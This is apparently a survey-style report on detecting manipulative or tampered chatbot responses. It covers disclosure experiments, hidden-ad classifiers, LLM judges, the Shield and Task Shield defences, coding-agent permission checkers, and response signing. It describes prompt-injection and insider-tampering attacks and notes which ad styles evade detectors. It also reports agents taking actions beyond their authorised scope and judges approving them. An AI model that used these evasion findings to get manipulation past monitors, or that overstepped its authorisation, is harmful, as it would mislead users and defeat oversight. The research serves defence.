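A simpler kind of warning tells people at the start what the chatbot is meant to achieve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each had a short conversation with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies without revealing its goal. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual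 instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label, and 6.3 with the instructions on display. The chatbot behaved the same way in all three groups because its server never received information about what each person had been shown.

The AI label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. At least 98% of people in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. This matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure that chatbot users know they are dealing with an AI. Knowing the chatbot's purpose led people to argue against it more in their own minds and to rate the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not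 end it early.

By contrast, the warning and "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop together lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 points. This difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The labels may have helped somewhat, but they probably did not halve the persuasive chatbot's advantage over mere placement, which would have required a fall of about 17 points.

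One likely reason is that the disclosures revealed different things. The bookshop's labels showed which books were sponsored, whereas the policy chatbot's instructions explained why it was about to make a particular argument. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's reasoning. The bookshop did warn shoppers that its chatbot would promote products, but it did not quote the chatbot's instructions. The bookshop's chatbot could also respond to the labels, and it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, while the policy chatbot had no opportunity to explain its disclosure away.

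The studies also measured different outcomes. Partial doubt shows up on an attitude scale but may not change which of five books a shopper chooses. If a chatbot makes one book seem far better than the rest, a shopper who believes only half of the praise will still choose it. Readers may also see no harm in accepting a promoted novel that looks enjoyable, while many people have political opinions they want to defend. The two studies cannot separate these explanations. Showing bookshop customers the chatbot's full instructions would be a good test of the first.

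For operators who want to be open, the evidence favours disclosing the aim and the instruction behind it rather than using a generic label. This does little against an insider with a hidden aim, who can write a false disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

### What warnings cost

People get used to warnings. Smith and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr both raise the possibility that the effect of warnings would fade with repetition, but each study covered a single session and neither measured this. Habituation is likely to be worse outside the laboratory, where some warnings would be false, because DISARM's participants saw warnings only about a chatbot that really was manipulative. Suppose someone reads 20 responses a day, one response in 10,000 is manipulated, and a check wrongly flags 1% of honest responses.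 That person would see a false warning about every five days and a manipulated response about every 500 days, so they would dismiss about a hundred false warnings before seeing a real one.

This is a reason to interrupt users only for findings with strong evidence, such as a mismatch between a recorded action and what the user requested. A weaker signal could appear as a small tag or go only to the operator for review.

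Warnings can also make people distrust honest responses. In the DISARM study, trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups by the end, after the researchers had explained the manipulation to everyone. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had seen the warnings. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so it is unknown whether such people would reject good advice. A test would need honest conversations, some of them with false warnings, and a measure of how much good advice people turned down. The disclosure in the policy experiment may likewise have prevented some well-founded persuasion, because the chatbot argued with facts and evidence.

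An operator that discloses its aims may also lose customers to one that hides them, unless someone can detect the concealment. Tang and colleagues found that people rated responses with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than responses without ads, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when the ads were disclosed. In the policy experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it and favoured stronger penalties.

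Users can get some protection without noticing manipulation. Maier and colleagues tested four short requests that users could add to their prompts when asking about flights. The strongest cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-weight models, which would bring their earlier average of 47% down to about 1%. It cut the rate to zero for two OpenAI models. As the paper's title advises, users can just ask for a table, and they can do so every time without seeing a warning or distrusting the chatbot. But the operator in that test had only hinted that the model should favor sponsored flights, and an insider could bypass the protection by removing the request from the prompt or editing the finished table.

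## Can software recognise manipulation from the text of a response?

Software can recognise an advertisement inserted into a finished response very accurately, but it is much worse at recognising subtler influence. DISARM avoided this problem by using the manipulating agent's own plan, but a deployed interface would have to work from R_A, the response on the screen. If software could detect manipulation from R_A alone, users could run the check on their own devices, without help from the operator or the model provider.

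### Training a detector on hidden advertisements

A response classifier is a program that labels a response as manipulated or honest. To train one, developers need many responses whose correct labels they already know. For each response, the classifier outputs a number ŷ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the response is manipulated. The training procedure then computes a penalty:

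loss = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

Here y is 1 for a manipulated response and 0 for an honest one. For a manipulated response, the penalty is about 0.1 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Training adjusts the classifier slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this over thousands of examples. Developers use a second set of responses to choose the final version, and a third set, not used in training, to measure how well it works.

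Correct labels are hard to get because nobody has a large collection of real responses known to contain hidden advertising. The Webis Generated Native Ads 2025 dataset therefore uses ads inserted by language models. Its 44,727 responses consist of 30,731 collected from four AI search services, mostly to commercial queries, and 13,996 altered versions with an ad added. In an example from Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, a competition that uses this dataset, someone asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker, and the original response describes three, all by brand. The altered version adds a question about whether the user would like cold brew on the go as well, and two sentences praising a bottle from the Bird & Blend Tea Co. Since the honest part also names brands, a detector can't simply look for brand names.

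*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) compares two main ways to find such ads. A sentence-pair classifier reads two sentences at a time and judges whether the second would follow the first in a response without ads. In the coffee example, it might detect the ad from the jump between the closing sentence and the question about drinking on the go. A word-tagging classifier reads the whole response and labels each word, or piece of a word, as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, other advertising text or ordinary text. It can therefore use the rest of the response to interpret each word, and its labels show where the ad is.

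### Changing the style of the ads

Heineking and colleagues trained seven classifiers. Three classified sentence pairs, two tagged words, and two simpler programs classified each sentence by its vocabulary. A classifier might only learn the writing patterns of the models that wrote its training ads, so the team also made nine new versions of the test set, changing the style of the ads, the models that wrote them, or both. The new styles were overt or covert, with either an emotional or a rational appeal.

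The table compares four of the classifiers on the original test set and on covert, rational ads written by newer models. The last two columns are calculated from the published results, as explained below.

| Classifier | Detection rate, original ads | Detection rate, covert rational ads | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real if 1 response in 1,000 has an ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, tagging words | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% | 31% |
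| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 80.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 62.7% | 1.0% | 8% |
| Random forest, single sentences | 91.4% | 43.0% | 5.3% | 2% |

ModernBERT and the smaller MiniLM are language models that developers can adapt to classify text. A random forest combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, which here depend on the words a sentence contains. All four classifiers look usable on the original ads. On the covert ads, the random forest misses more than half, while the word-tagging version of ModernBERT misses about one in ninety. Much of that robustness seems to come from tagging words, because the sentence-pair version of ModernBERT misses about one in five.

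Covert ads were significantly harder to find than overt ones in 26 of 28 comparisons. Rational ads were harder to find than emotional ones in 20 of 28, perhaps because an emotional appeal needs extra words that a classifier can detect. An advertiser trying to avoid detection would therefore do best with a brief, factual mention, which is also the style closest to an honest recommendation.

Adding a second classifier of the same type would help less than its own detection rate suggests. Of the ads missed by at least one of the two sentence-pair models with the most similar errors, about 45% were missed by both. Finding the exact text of an ad was also harder than flagging the response. The best classifier exactly marked 82% of the labelled passages in the original ads and 69% in the covert rational ones, so an ad blocker that deleted the marked text would often leave part of an ad behind or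 remove text that wasn't advertising.

Other detectors trained on similar data performed less well. Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *IU-NLP at Touché*, trained two classifiers on an earlier version of the dataset. The first, given only the response, found just 34.6% of the ads, though 97.7% of its alarms were correct. The second, also given the user's query, found 75.8% of the ads, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures come from the paper's results table and contradict its abstract, which reports almost perfect scores.

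### False alarms when ads are rare

Heineking and colleagues report precision, the share of alarms that are real, for a test set in which 31% of the responses contained an ad. Their figures also reveal the false-alarm rate. The best classifier missed 3 of the 1,904 ads and so caught 1,901, with a precision of 0.995:

1,901 / (1,901 + false alarms) ≈ 0.995

This gives 9 or 10 false alarms among the 4,316 responses without ads, a rate of about 0.22%.

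If only one response in 1,000 contained an ad, then in a million responses the classifier would flag 998 of the 1,000 with ads and roughly 2,200 without. About 31% of its alarms would be real, compared with 99.5% in the test set. Because the false-alarm rate is estimated from only nine or ten errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.4%, which would make between a fifth and a half of the alarms real.

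Two false alarms for every real one may be acceptable in a tool that highlights a suspicious sentence for the user to judge, but would be a poor basis for accusing an operator. The false-alarm rate could also be higher in practice, because the honest test responses came from the same four search services as the training data. An honest shop chatbot that is enthusiastic about everything the shop sells might set off many more false alarms.

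### Other kinds of hidden influence

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested detectors on ten kinds of hidden influence, including invented consensus, false authority, deliberate vagueness, political slant and insecure code. For each kind, they generated 400 responses, half with the influence and half without. Trained classifiers did very badly when the same kind of influence appeared in a context missing from their training data. For several kinds, their F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.15. The classifiers also flagged harmless responses that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

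The team then asked language models to judge the responses. In one test, the instructions described the kind of influence to look for. In another, the team asked only whether the response was manipulative.

| Judge | Kind described: detection rate | Kind described: false-alarm rate | General question: detection rate | General question: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 10% | 80% | 19% |
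| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 11% | 73% | 10% |
| o3 | 78% | 10% | 48% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 15% | 98% | 66% |

The general question is closer to what users need, since they don't know what kind of manipulation to expect. On that question, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative responses, and Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the honest ones. The gap between detection and false-alarm rates was 63 percentage points for GPT-5.4, only slightly wider than the 61 points for the much older GPT-4.1. If one response in 1,000 were manipulative, fewer than one in 100 of GPT-5.4's alarms would be real.

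Srivastav and colleagues deliberately made the influence obvious, so these judges would probably do worse on subtler cases. However, some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because a response could contain a second kind of influence that wasn't included in its label. The paper suggests that the difficulty is fundamental, but the evidence doesn't establish this because all of these judges predate the current generation of models.

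### When people disagree about what is manipulative

With subtler influence, even the correct label can be in doubt. Researchers often check their labels by having two people annotate the same texts and calculating kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two people each labelled a random 90% of replies harmless, they would agree on 82% of the replies, with a kappa of zero.

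Raw agreement can therefore be misleading. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies persuasion and deception between AI agents, pairs of annotators agreed on 76% of one set of judgements and 68% of another. Chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement in the first set and 56% in the second, so the kappas were 0.14 and 0.27. The second set was more reliable despite its lower raw agreement.

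In the DISARM pilot, two team members independently annotated 100 replies. Their kappas ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, which Smith and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. A language-model classifier's labels barely agreed with either annotator's, with kappas between 0.010 and 0.106. The task was harder than deciding whether a reply was manipulative, because DISARM's scheme distinguishes 17 tactics and five hidden incentives. A classifier that can't name the tactic might still tell manipulative replies from honest ones.

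*CogManip* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Its AI judge and human annotators scored 1,680 conversations for manipulation, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.459 after the researchers adjusted for each annotator's scoring habits. The relationship is real, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. The paper treats the correlation as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. A correlation of this size might be enough to compare the average behaviour of two chatbots, but it is too weak to decide whether a particular conversation was manipulative.

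*Why2Speak* (2026), which had the same problem in a different labelling task, argues that an automatic labeller can't be more reliable than the labelling scheme it applies. This is true when human opinion is the only standard. But in the advertising dataset, the researchers know which responses contain ads because they had them inserted, so a classifier can outperform human readers. The plans written by DISARM's manipulating agent could provide similar labels for training, although the pilot compared its classifier only with the two annotators.

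### The model's uncertainty

A model produces a probability for every word it might write next, and these probabilities can contain evidence of manipulation that is missing from the wording. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the probabilities reveal that someone altered a question before it reached the model. Seven models answered factual questions in one to three words. The alteration was an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the topic or an irrelevant fact.

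One of the team's three measures was entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one word and high when it spreads the probability over several. The team trained random forests on the three measures and reported the AUC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen altered case above an unaltered one, and is 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for a single kind of alteration averaged 95% for the instruction, 87% for the false statement and 89% for the irrelevant fact. A detector for all three kinds of alteration averaged 59%.

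The kinds of alteration affect uncertainty differently, which helps explain the drop. On one set of questions, the average entropy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was 0.35 without interference. It rose to 0.61 when the model received the instruction to answer wrongly, but fell to 0.26 when it received a false statement. The false statements led it to wrong answers on more than two thirds of the questions it had previously answered correctly. An alarm for high uncertainty would miss many of these cases, because the false statements tended to make the model more confident. An honest operator may have a better chance of detecting the manipulation by looking for the false statement in the incoming text.

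Even the good results may partly reflect an ability to recognise wrong answers in general, rather than tampering, because the unaltered examples included only questions that the model had answered correctly. The entropy of unaltered answers also varies with the questions. For one model, it averaged 0.28 on one question set and 0.49 on another. The models are now old, and Fastowski and colleagues did not test long responses, where a few altered words could have little effect on the average.

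This signal is also unavailable to most users, because applications normally display words without their probabilities. An operator could use it if the provider supplies the probabilities, but a dishonest one could withhold or falsify them. If an insider edits R_L after it arrives, the model's original probabilities contain no evidence of the edit.

### Why a slanted comparison may leave no trace

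An ad for a new product must add the product's name to the response, usually with some reason to want it, even though the honest response might never have mentioned it. In the Webis dataset, a model also added each ad after another system had finished the response, which can leave a break in the subject or style. Heineking and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to test responses that favour an advertiser from the start. Those responses would have no such break, so the 99% detection rates may not apply to them.

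A comparison can be slanted without containing anything unusual. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot to compare a banana with a pear, the response should name both. An insider who wants to sell bananas could instruct the chatbot to mention that bananas are easy to carry and that pears bruise, but leave out that pears have more fibre. Every sentence would be true, and an honest chatbot might have written any of them. The model might also assign a high probability to each word, since it would be following a clear instruction and stating familiar facts.

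The bookshop chatbot used similar methods when it attached caveats to the books it wasn't promoting or described them without enthusiasm. A classifier could learn that this pattern is common in manipulated responses, but honest reviewers also criticise some books and praise others. To tell whether the criticism was fair, a checker would need to know about the books or see how the same chatbot describes them when it has no sponsor.

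## Can a check at both ends show that the application changed the meaning?

A check at both ends can catch an application that inserts a plain instruction or rewrites a response. It is much less reliable when the user never said what the application was allowed to add. Shield, the 2023 defence, runs as a service beside the model. It compares the user's query, P_U, with the application's prompt, P_A, and the model's raw response, R_L, with the response shown, R_A.

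### How Shield works

Shield relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The signer's software first condenses the message m into a number H(m), called a hash, which comes out differently if anyone changes the message. In the scheme that Shield uses, the signature is

σ = H(m)^a mod n

where a is the secret key and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows the public numbers b and n can compute σ^b mod n and check that it equals H(m). With toy values of n = 33, a = 7 and b = 3, a message whose hash is 4 gets the signature 16, and 16³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4. If someone alters the message, its hash is no longer 4 and the check fails. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out a from b and n.

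Jiang and colleagues give the user one pair of keys and Shield another. A question then goes through seven steps:

1. The user's software adds a session number to P_U, signs both and sends them to the application.
2. The application builds P_A as usual and sends it to Shield with the signed query.
3. Shield verifies the signature. It then sends the model P_U and P_A, with an instruction to report whether P_A departs from P_U.
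4. If the model reports no attack, Shield sends it P_A to answer. If the model reports an attack, Shield sends it only P_U. The application receives R_L in either case.
5. The application turns R_L into R_A and sends R_A to Shield.
6. Shield has the model compare R_A with R_L. If the model reports no attack, Shield signs R_A and the session number. Otherwise it signs R_L instead.
7. The user's software verifies Shield's signature before accepting the response.

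The application can no longer invent a query in the user's name or edit a response after Shield has signed it. Steps 3 and 6 still rely on the model to judge whether the text is fit to release.

The user's software also has to be outside the operator's control. If the shop's own web page signed the queries and verified the responses, a dishonest shop could fake both.

### The banana and the pear

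In an honest run, the customer signs a request to compare a banana with a pear, and the application adds its usual instructions and product descriptions. The first check should find nothing that favours either fruit. The model then writes a balanced R_L, and the application may add a heading. The second check should find no new preference. Shield then signs R_A, and the customer reads it.

In one example from Jiang and colleagues, an insider added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to prefer bananas. GPT-4 labelled this prompt as biased, so Shield discarded it and sent the model only the customer's question. In their other example, the insider left the prompt alone and rewrote R_L to call bananas the preferred choice. GPT-4 labelled the rewritten response as biased too, and Shield returned the signed R_L instead.

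The second check will not catch an added sentence that the first check misses. In that case R_L already favours bananas, so the insider can pass it on unchanged, and comparing R_L with R_A will show no difference.

### What the 2023 tests found

The table gives the share of attacks that Shield detected with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the judge.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Product bias, altered query | 100% | 100% |
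| Product bias, altered system prompt | 92% | 100% |
| Product bias, rewritten response | 71% | 99% |
| Explicit insults planted in the database | 100% | 100% |
| Milder insults planted in the database | 86% | 100% |
| Insults, altered system prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Invented customer reviews, altered system prompt | 56% | 80% |
| Requests for personal data, altered system prompt | 36% | 100% |
| Wrong translations, altered system prompt | 100% | 100% |
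| False answers about a document, altered system prompt | 98% | 100% |

Rewriting the response is the most direct test of whether the judge can compare meanings, because the judge sees two finished texts and no instruction that would reveal the attack. Of the bias attacks, GPT-3.5 did worst on this one, while GPT-4 had almost no trouble with it. Reading the prompt also helped detect insults. A filter that scored only the toxicity of GPT-4's responses, set to its middle threshold, caught 44% of the insults caused by an altered system prompt and none of the milder planted ones.

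Most of these attacks were easy to recognise, because the inserted text stated its aim openly. Jiang and colleagues also wrote the judge a separate instruction for each kind of harm, describing what to look for. These tests don't establish that Shield works whatever the attacker's aim, though Jiang and colleagues believe it does. In Srivastav and colleagues' tests, most judges missed more cases when the instructions didn't describe the kind of influence to look for.

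The tests also give no false-alarm rate, because the "neutral" figure for runs without an attack counts only how many queries were answered. That figure is a little more informative for the application that answers questions about documents, because a false alarm that removed the document would probably have spoiled the answer. All 100 of its attack-free questions got a satisfactory answer. Even if every false alarm would spoil an answer, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

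### Comparing a task with an agent's actions

Later work mostly compares the user's request with what an agent is about to do. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, describe an early version, which is unrelated to Shield despite the name. A language model extracts every instruction from the agent's plans, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. It then scores from 0 to 1 how far each instruction e contributes to each task t that the user set:

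C(e) = Σ c(e, t)

If the total is zero, the system blocks the tool call or adds a warning, and reminds the agent of the user's goals. The team tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The strongest attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases without the defence and 2.1% with it. The share of user tasks completed under that attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%.

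This rule works for a planted order to send money to a stranger, which contributes nothing to the user's task. It would probably miss a planted product preference, because a sentence in favour of bananas helps answer a question about which fruit to buy.

A low attack success rate does not measure how often a check interrupts honest work. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) measured this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Annotators labelled 2,264 actions, of which 1,000 did not serve the user's task. The paper compares its own check, DeAction, with Task Shield and with InferAct, which infers a task from the agent's behaviour and compares it with the real one. All three used GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judge. The last column is calculated from the published results.

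| Check | Detection rate | Share of alarms that were real | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 76.8% | 89.9% | 7% |
| Task Shield | 73.6% | 61.3% | 37% |
| InferAct | 70.1% | 56.0% | 44% |

Ning and colleagues had to adapt the two older checks to this setting, which may have put those checks at a disadvantage. DeAction's false-alarm rate is high for everyday use. If one action in 1,000 were off-task, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. But in live tests with a different judge, DeAction cut the success rate of planted instructions against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6%, while the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 42.9% to 40.7%.

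Another system, *AgentTracer* (2026), flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) in runs without an attack. If such errors were independent, about half of 20-step tasks would contain at least one false alarm.

A check in wide use has a much lower false-alarm rate. Claude Code, a coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model, rather than the user, decides whether to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, a quick first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a second pass with written reasoning cut this to 0.4%. The full check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

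In a later company experiment, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than an automatic check did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check stopped 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

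### Where refinement ends

Because applications are supposed to add to a query, the judge has to separate useful additions from manipulative ones. The shop's database in the 2023 experiment included current promotions. Suppose pears are on offer this week and the application adds this to the prompt. The prompt now favours pears, although the customer's question did not, but most customers would want to know about the offer. If the shop mentions offers only on the products that earn it the most, the same sentence serves a hidden aim. The judge was told to report "any additional biased information", which doesn't make clear whether the pear offer counts, and it can't tell from either message how the shop chooses which offers to mention.

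Agents have the same problem. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete a to-do list. The entries become legitimate tasks although the user never typed them, and an entry planted by someone else looks the same as the others.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this ambiguity matters. The researchers ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files for a range of project tickets. The requests often didn't say whose files the agent could delete, but the benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own. Claude Code's automatic checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the answer key, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

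Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. The team then added to each request one sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and software component, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
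| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for the missing sentence. With the original requests, Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a more capable one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer, which Claude Code treats as a block.

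These figures conflict with Anthropic's less than they appear to. A command that leaks passwords is dangerous whatever the user wanted, but whether deleting a file is wrong can depend on a rule the user had in mind. Yang and colleagues chose a benchmark that deliberately leaves such rules out, so its miss rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use. The sentences they added were also complete because they came from the answer key, and few users would write complete ones themselves.

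Product bias is more like the deleted files than the leaked passwords. Shield's equivalent of the added sentence would be a statement of what the application may contribute, such as facts about the products named in the query and current offers on them. The judge could then compare P_A with both P_U and that statement. Nobody appears to have tested this on recommendations. The user or the model provider would have to approve the statement, because a dishonest operator would write one that permits the manipulation.

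Even a clear rule doesn't guarantee the right verdict. When the scope was stated, Codex's checker still approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. A judge might excuse a slight preference for bananas for the same reason.

### How much the judge should read

The judge is also a language model, so an attacker could plant text in the shop's database that targets both the judge and the chatbot. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about their check could adapt to it.

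One protection is to withhold untrusted text from the judge. Anthropic's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs or the agent's explanations. Google built a similar check into Chrome, where the judge receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content.

Withholding text also hides evidence. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in an earlier tool output. In a common test procedure with the scope stated, Yang and colleagues found that judges missed 60% of wrongful cancellations without the tool outputs and 4% with them. Shield can't avoid the risk by withholding P_A, because it has to judge P_A's wording.

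### Extra calls, and who makes them

An ordinary question needs one model call. With Shield it needs three: one to check the prompt, one to answer it and one to check the response. If an agent makes k calls for a single question, and Shield checks every prompt and the final response, the total is 2k + 1 calls. When k is 10, that is 21 calls instead of 10.

Jiang and colleagues report that Shield less than doubled the number of tokens, but they measured this on runs with an altered system prompt, where an alarm replaces the long P_A with the short P_U. A run without tampering uses more tokens. If P_A has p tokens and the response has r, the model normally processes p + r. With both checks, it reads P_A twice, writes R_L once and then reads R_L and R_A, which takes at least 2p + 3r. For a 200-token prompt and a 100-token response, the total rises from 300 to at least 700. The application also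 can't display the response word by word, because the second check needs the finished text.

Quick screening reduces the overhead of checking. DeAction's first stage approved 45% of actions in an average of 3.2 seconds, and overall, DeAction's checks took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step. Using smaller models for the screening and for summaries of earlier steps cut the cost by 65% while keeping detection similar, but a smaller model did noticeably worse at the detailed analysis.

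The model provider has to offer Shield, since the application can't be trusted to check itself. Some large companies now offer part of this check. Microsoft's *Task adherence* describes a service that compares an agent's tool calls and responses with the user's request. But the developer decides whether to call it, so it helps an honest operator against outsiders but doesn't stop an insider. Shield protects against insiders only if users' software rejects responses without a valid signature. A provider could also sign R_L without judging its meaning, which would take less work but leave the comparison to the user.

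### After an alarm

When Shield detects an attack, the customer receives an ordinary signed response with no warning. A customer whose shop has just tried to push bananas would therefore keep using it. After a false alarm, the response lacks the shop's prices and stock, again with no warning, and the model may guess at them.

Newer systems make the problem visible to the agent or the user. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for a block so that it can try another way. It returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Chrome also returns control after repeated rejections, according to 9to5Google. With DeAction, agents corrected 78% of flagged actions after receiving an explanation.

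Shield could similarly add a short notice that the response was written without the shop's material. The notice would be accurate even after a false alarm, so Shield would not be accusing an honest shop. Shield would have to sign the notice and the response together, because a dishonest application could otherwise remove the notice before the customer saw it.

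## What can signatures and attested software prove about a response?

A signature can prove that a message hasn't changed since a known party signed it, and protected hardware can prove which program handled it. Neither can prove that a response is fair or true. Shield combines signatures with a language model's judgement of meaning, but other designs establish only where a text came from and who changed it on the way. Their checks are much more reliable than Shield's but cover less.

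### Why encrypted connections don't stop a relay

A client, meaning the program that calls the model, normally reaches a provider over TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS encrypts traffic between two computers, reveals any change made in transit and lets the client confirm the server's identity. But a relay is a legitimate endpoint of two separate TLS connections, one with the client and one with the provider, so it can decrypt the provider's response and encrypt a different one for the client. The client's check still succeeds because the text came from the relay.

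Encrypting everything between the client and the provider would block the relay's access to the messages, but the relay has to read at least the model's name to route a request. A direct connection would also solve the problem, but the user would lose the benefits of the relay.

Checking the content is a poor substitute. The 30% detection rate on coding tasks in *Rewriting the Response Path* came from the best detector, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. This detector is a filter that uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is. It caught 9% of the changes in bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. A prompt-injection classifier caught 2% of the changes in the coding tasks and 9% in the Django fixes. Flagging 5% of responses at random would have caught about 5% of the changes. These detectors flag harmful or odd text, and a substituted line of code may be neither.

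### Signing only what an agent will execute

The same paper proposes a remedy called sign-c. It borrows an idea from email, where the sender's domain signs chosen parts of a message so that the signature survives forwarding. Only two programs hold secret keys: a signing program that runs next to the model, and a small local program, the shim, that runs next to the agent.

A model's response to a coding agent contains prose for the developer and structured fields that determine what the agent does next. sign-c signs only the structured fields: the tool calls, in order, and the stated reason why the model stopped. The signing program first puts them into a standard form, because honest relays often rearrange fields or change the spacing. A tool call that lists the file before the action means the same as one that lists the action first, but an ordinary signature over the raw text would fail.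 The signed record is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request, c is the part to be executed, κ puts each into standard form and H is a hash. The request's hash ties the tool calls to the question that led to them, and the session and turn numbers stop a relay from reusing an old signed response. The shim computes b again from what it sent and received, and the agent acts only if the result matches exactly. The shim also signs outgoing requests, so the signing program can detect a relay that changes the question.

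The researchers tried signing more and less than this on 439 pairs of genuine and altered responses. A signature over the raw text rejected genuine responses when a relay reordered even one field, and a signature that included the prose rejected every reformatted response. Signing less left some changes to the executed part undetected.

A relay could remove the signature, so the shim keeps a record of which routes should carry signatures and treats a missing one as a failure. The relay can still refuse to forward the response, but then the user sees an outage. This check depends on the shim getting the provider's public key, and the requirement that responses on this route be signed, from somewhere the relay doesn't control. The shim can fetch both directly from the provider's website, or they can come with its signed installation file.

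In tests, sign-c rejected every tampered response and raised no false alarms on 694 untampered ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the median model call, which took nearly 18 seconds. Few users would notice that delay even in a one-second call, where it would add about 0.3%.

The lack of false alarms is less certain to carry over. Even if the 694 responses were typical, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.4%. The responses all passed through a single relay program. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not streamed responses that a relay takes apart and reassembles, or conversions between providers' formats. The researchers ran the signing program themselves, so the tests don't show how well it would fit into a provider's own systems.

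Leaving prose unsigned matters more for manipulation. If the shop's chatbot used a relay, the relay could add a sentence praising bananas and every sign-c check would still pass. An agent that runs code from the body of a response, rather than from a tool call, would also need an extended version of sign-c.

### Binding a whole response to its request

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that covers the prose as well. The provider, or another party the client trusts, adds a signed statement containing a hash of the request and a hash of the complete response. The client computes both hashes itself and compares them with the signed ones. Adding a sentence to the response would change the second hash.

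Like sign-c, AEX puts the data into a standard form first. The client can bind the whole request, or only named fields, because a company's gateway may legitimately add data such as a tracking number. It can also bind the absence of a field, so that an intermediary can't add a list of tools undetected to a request that had none.

For responses that arrive in pieces, AEX links the hashes in a chain:

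L_i = H(L_{i−1} ‖ H(i ‖ piece_i))

‖ means joining two values, and the starting value L_0 comes from the request. If anyone drops, adds, changes or reorders a piece, the final value is different. The provider signs that final value and can also sign intermediate values so the client can verify what has arrived so far. Without those intermediate signatures, an agent that acts on an early tool call does so before the client can verify it.

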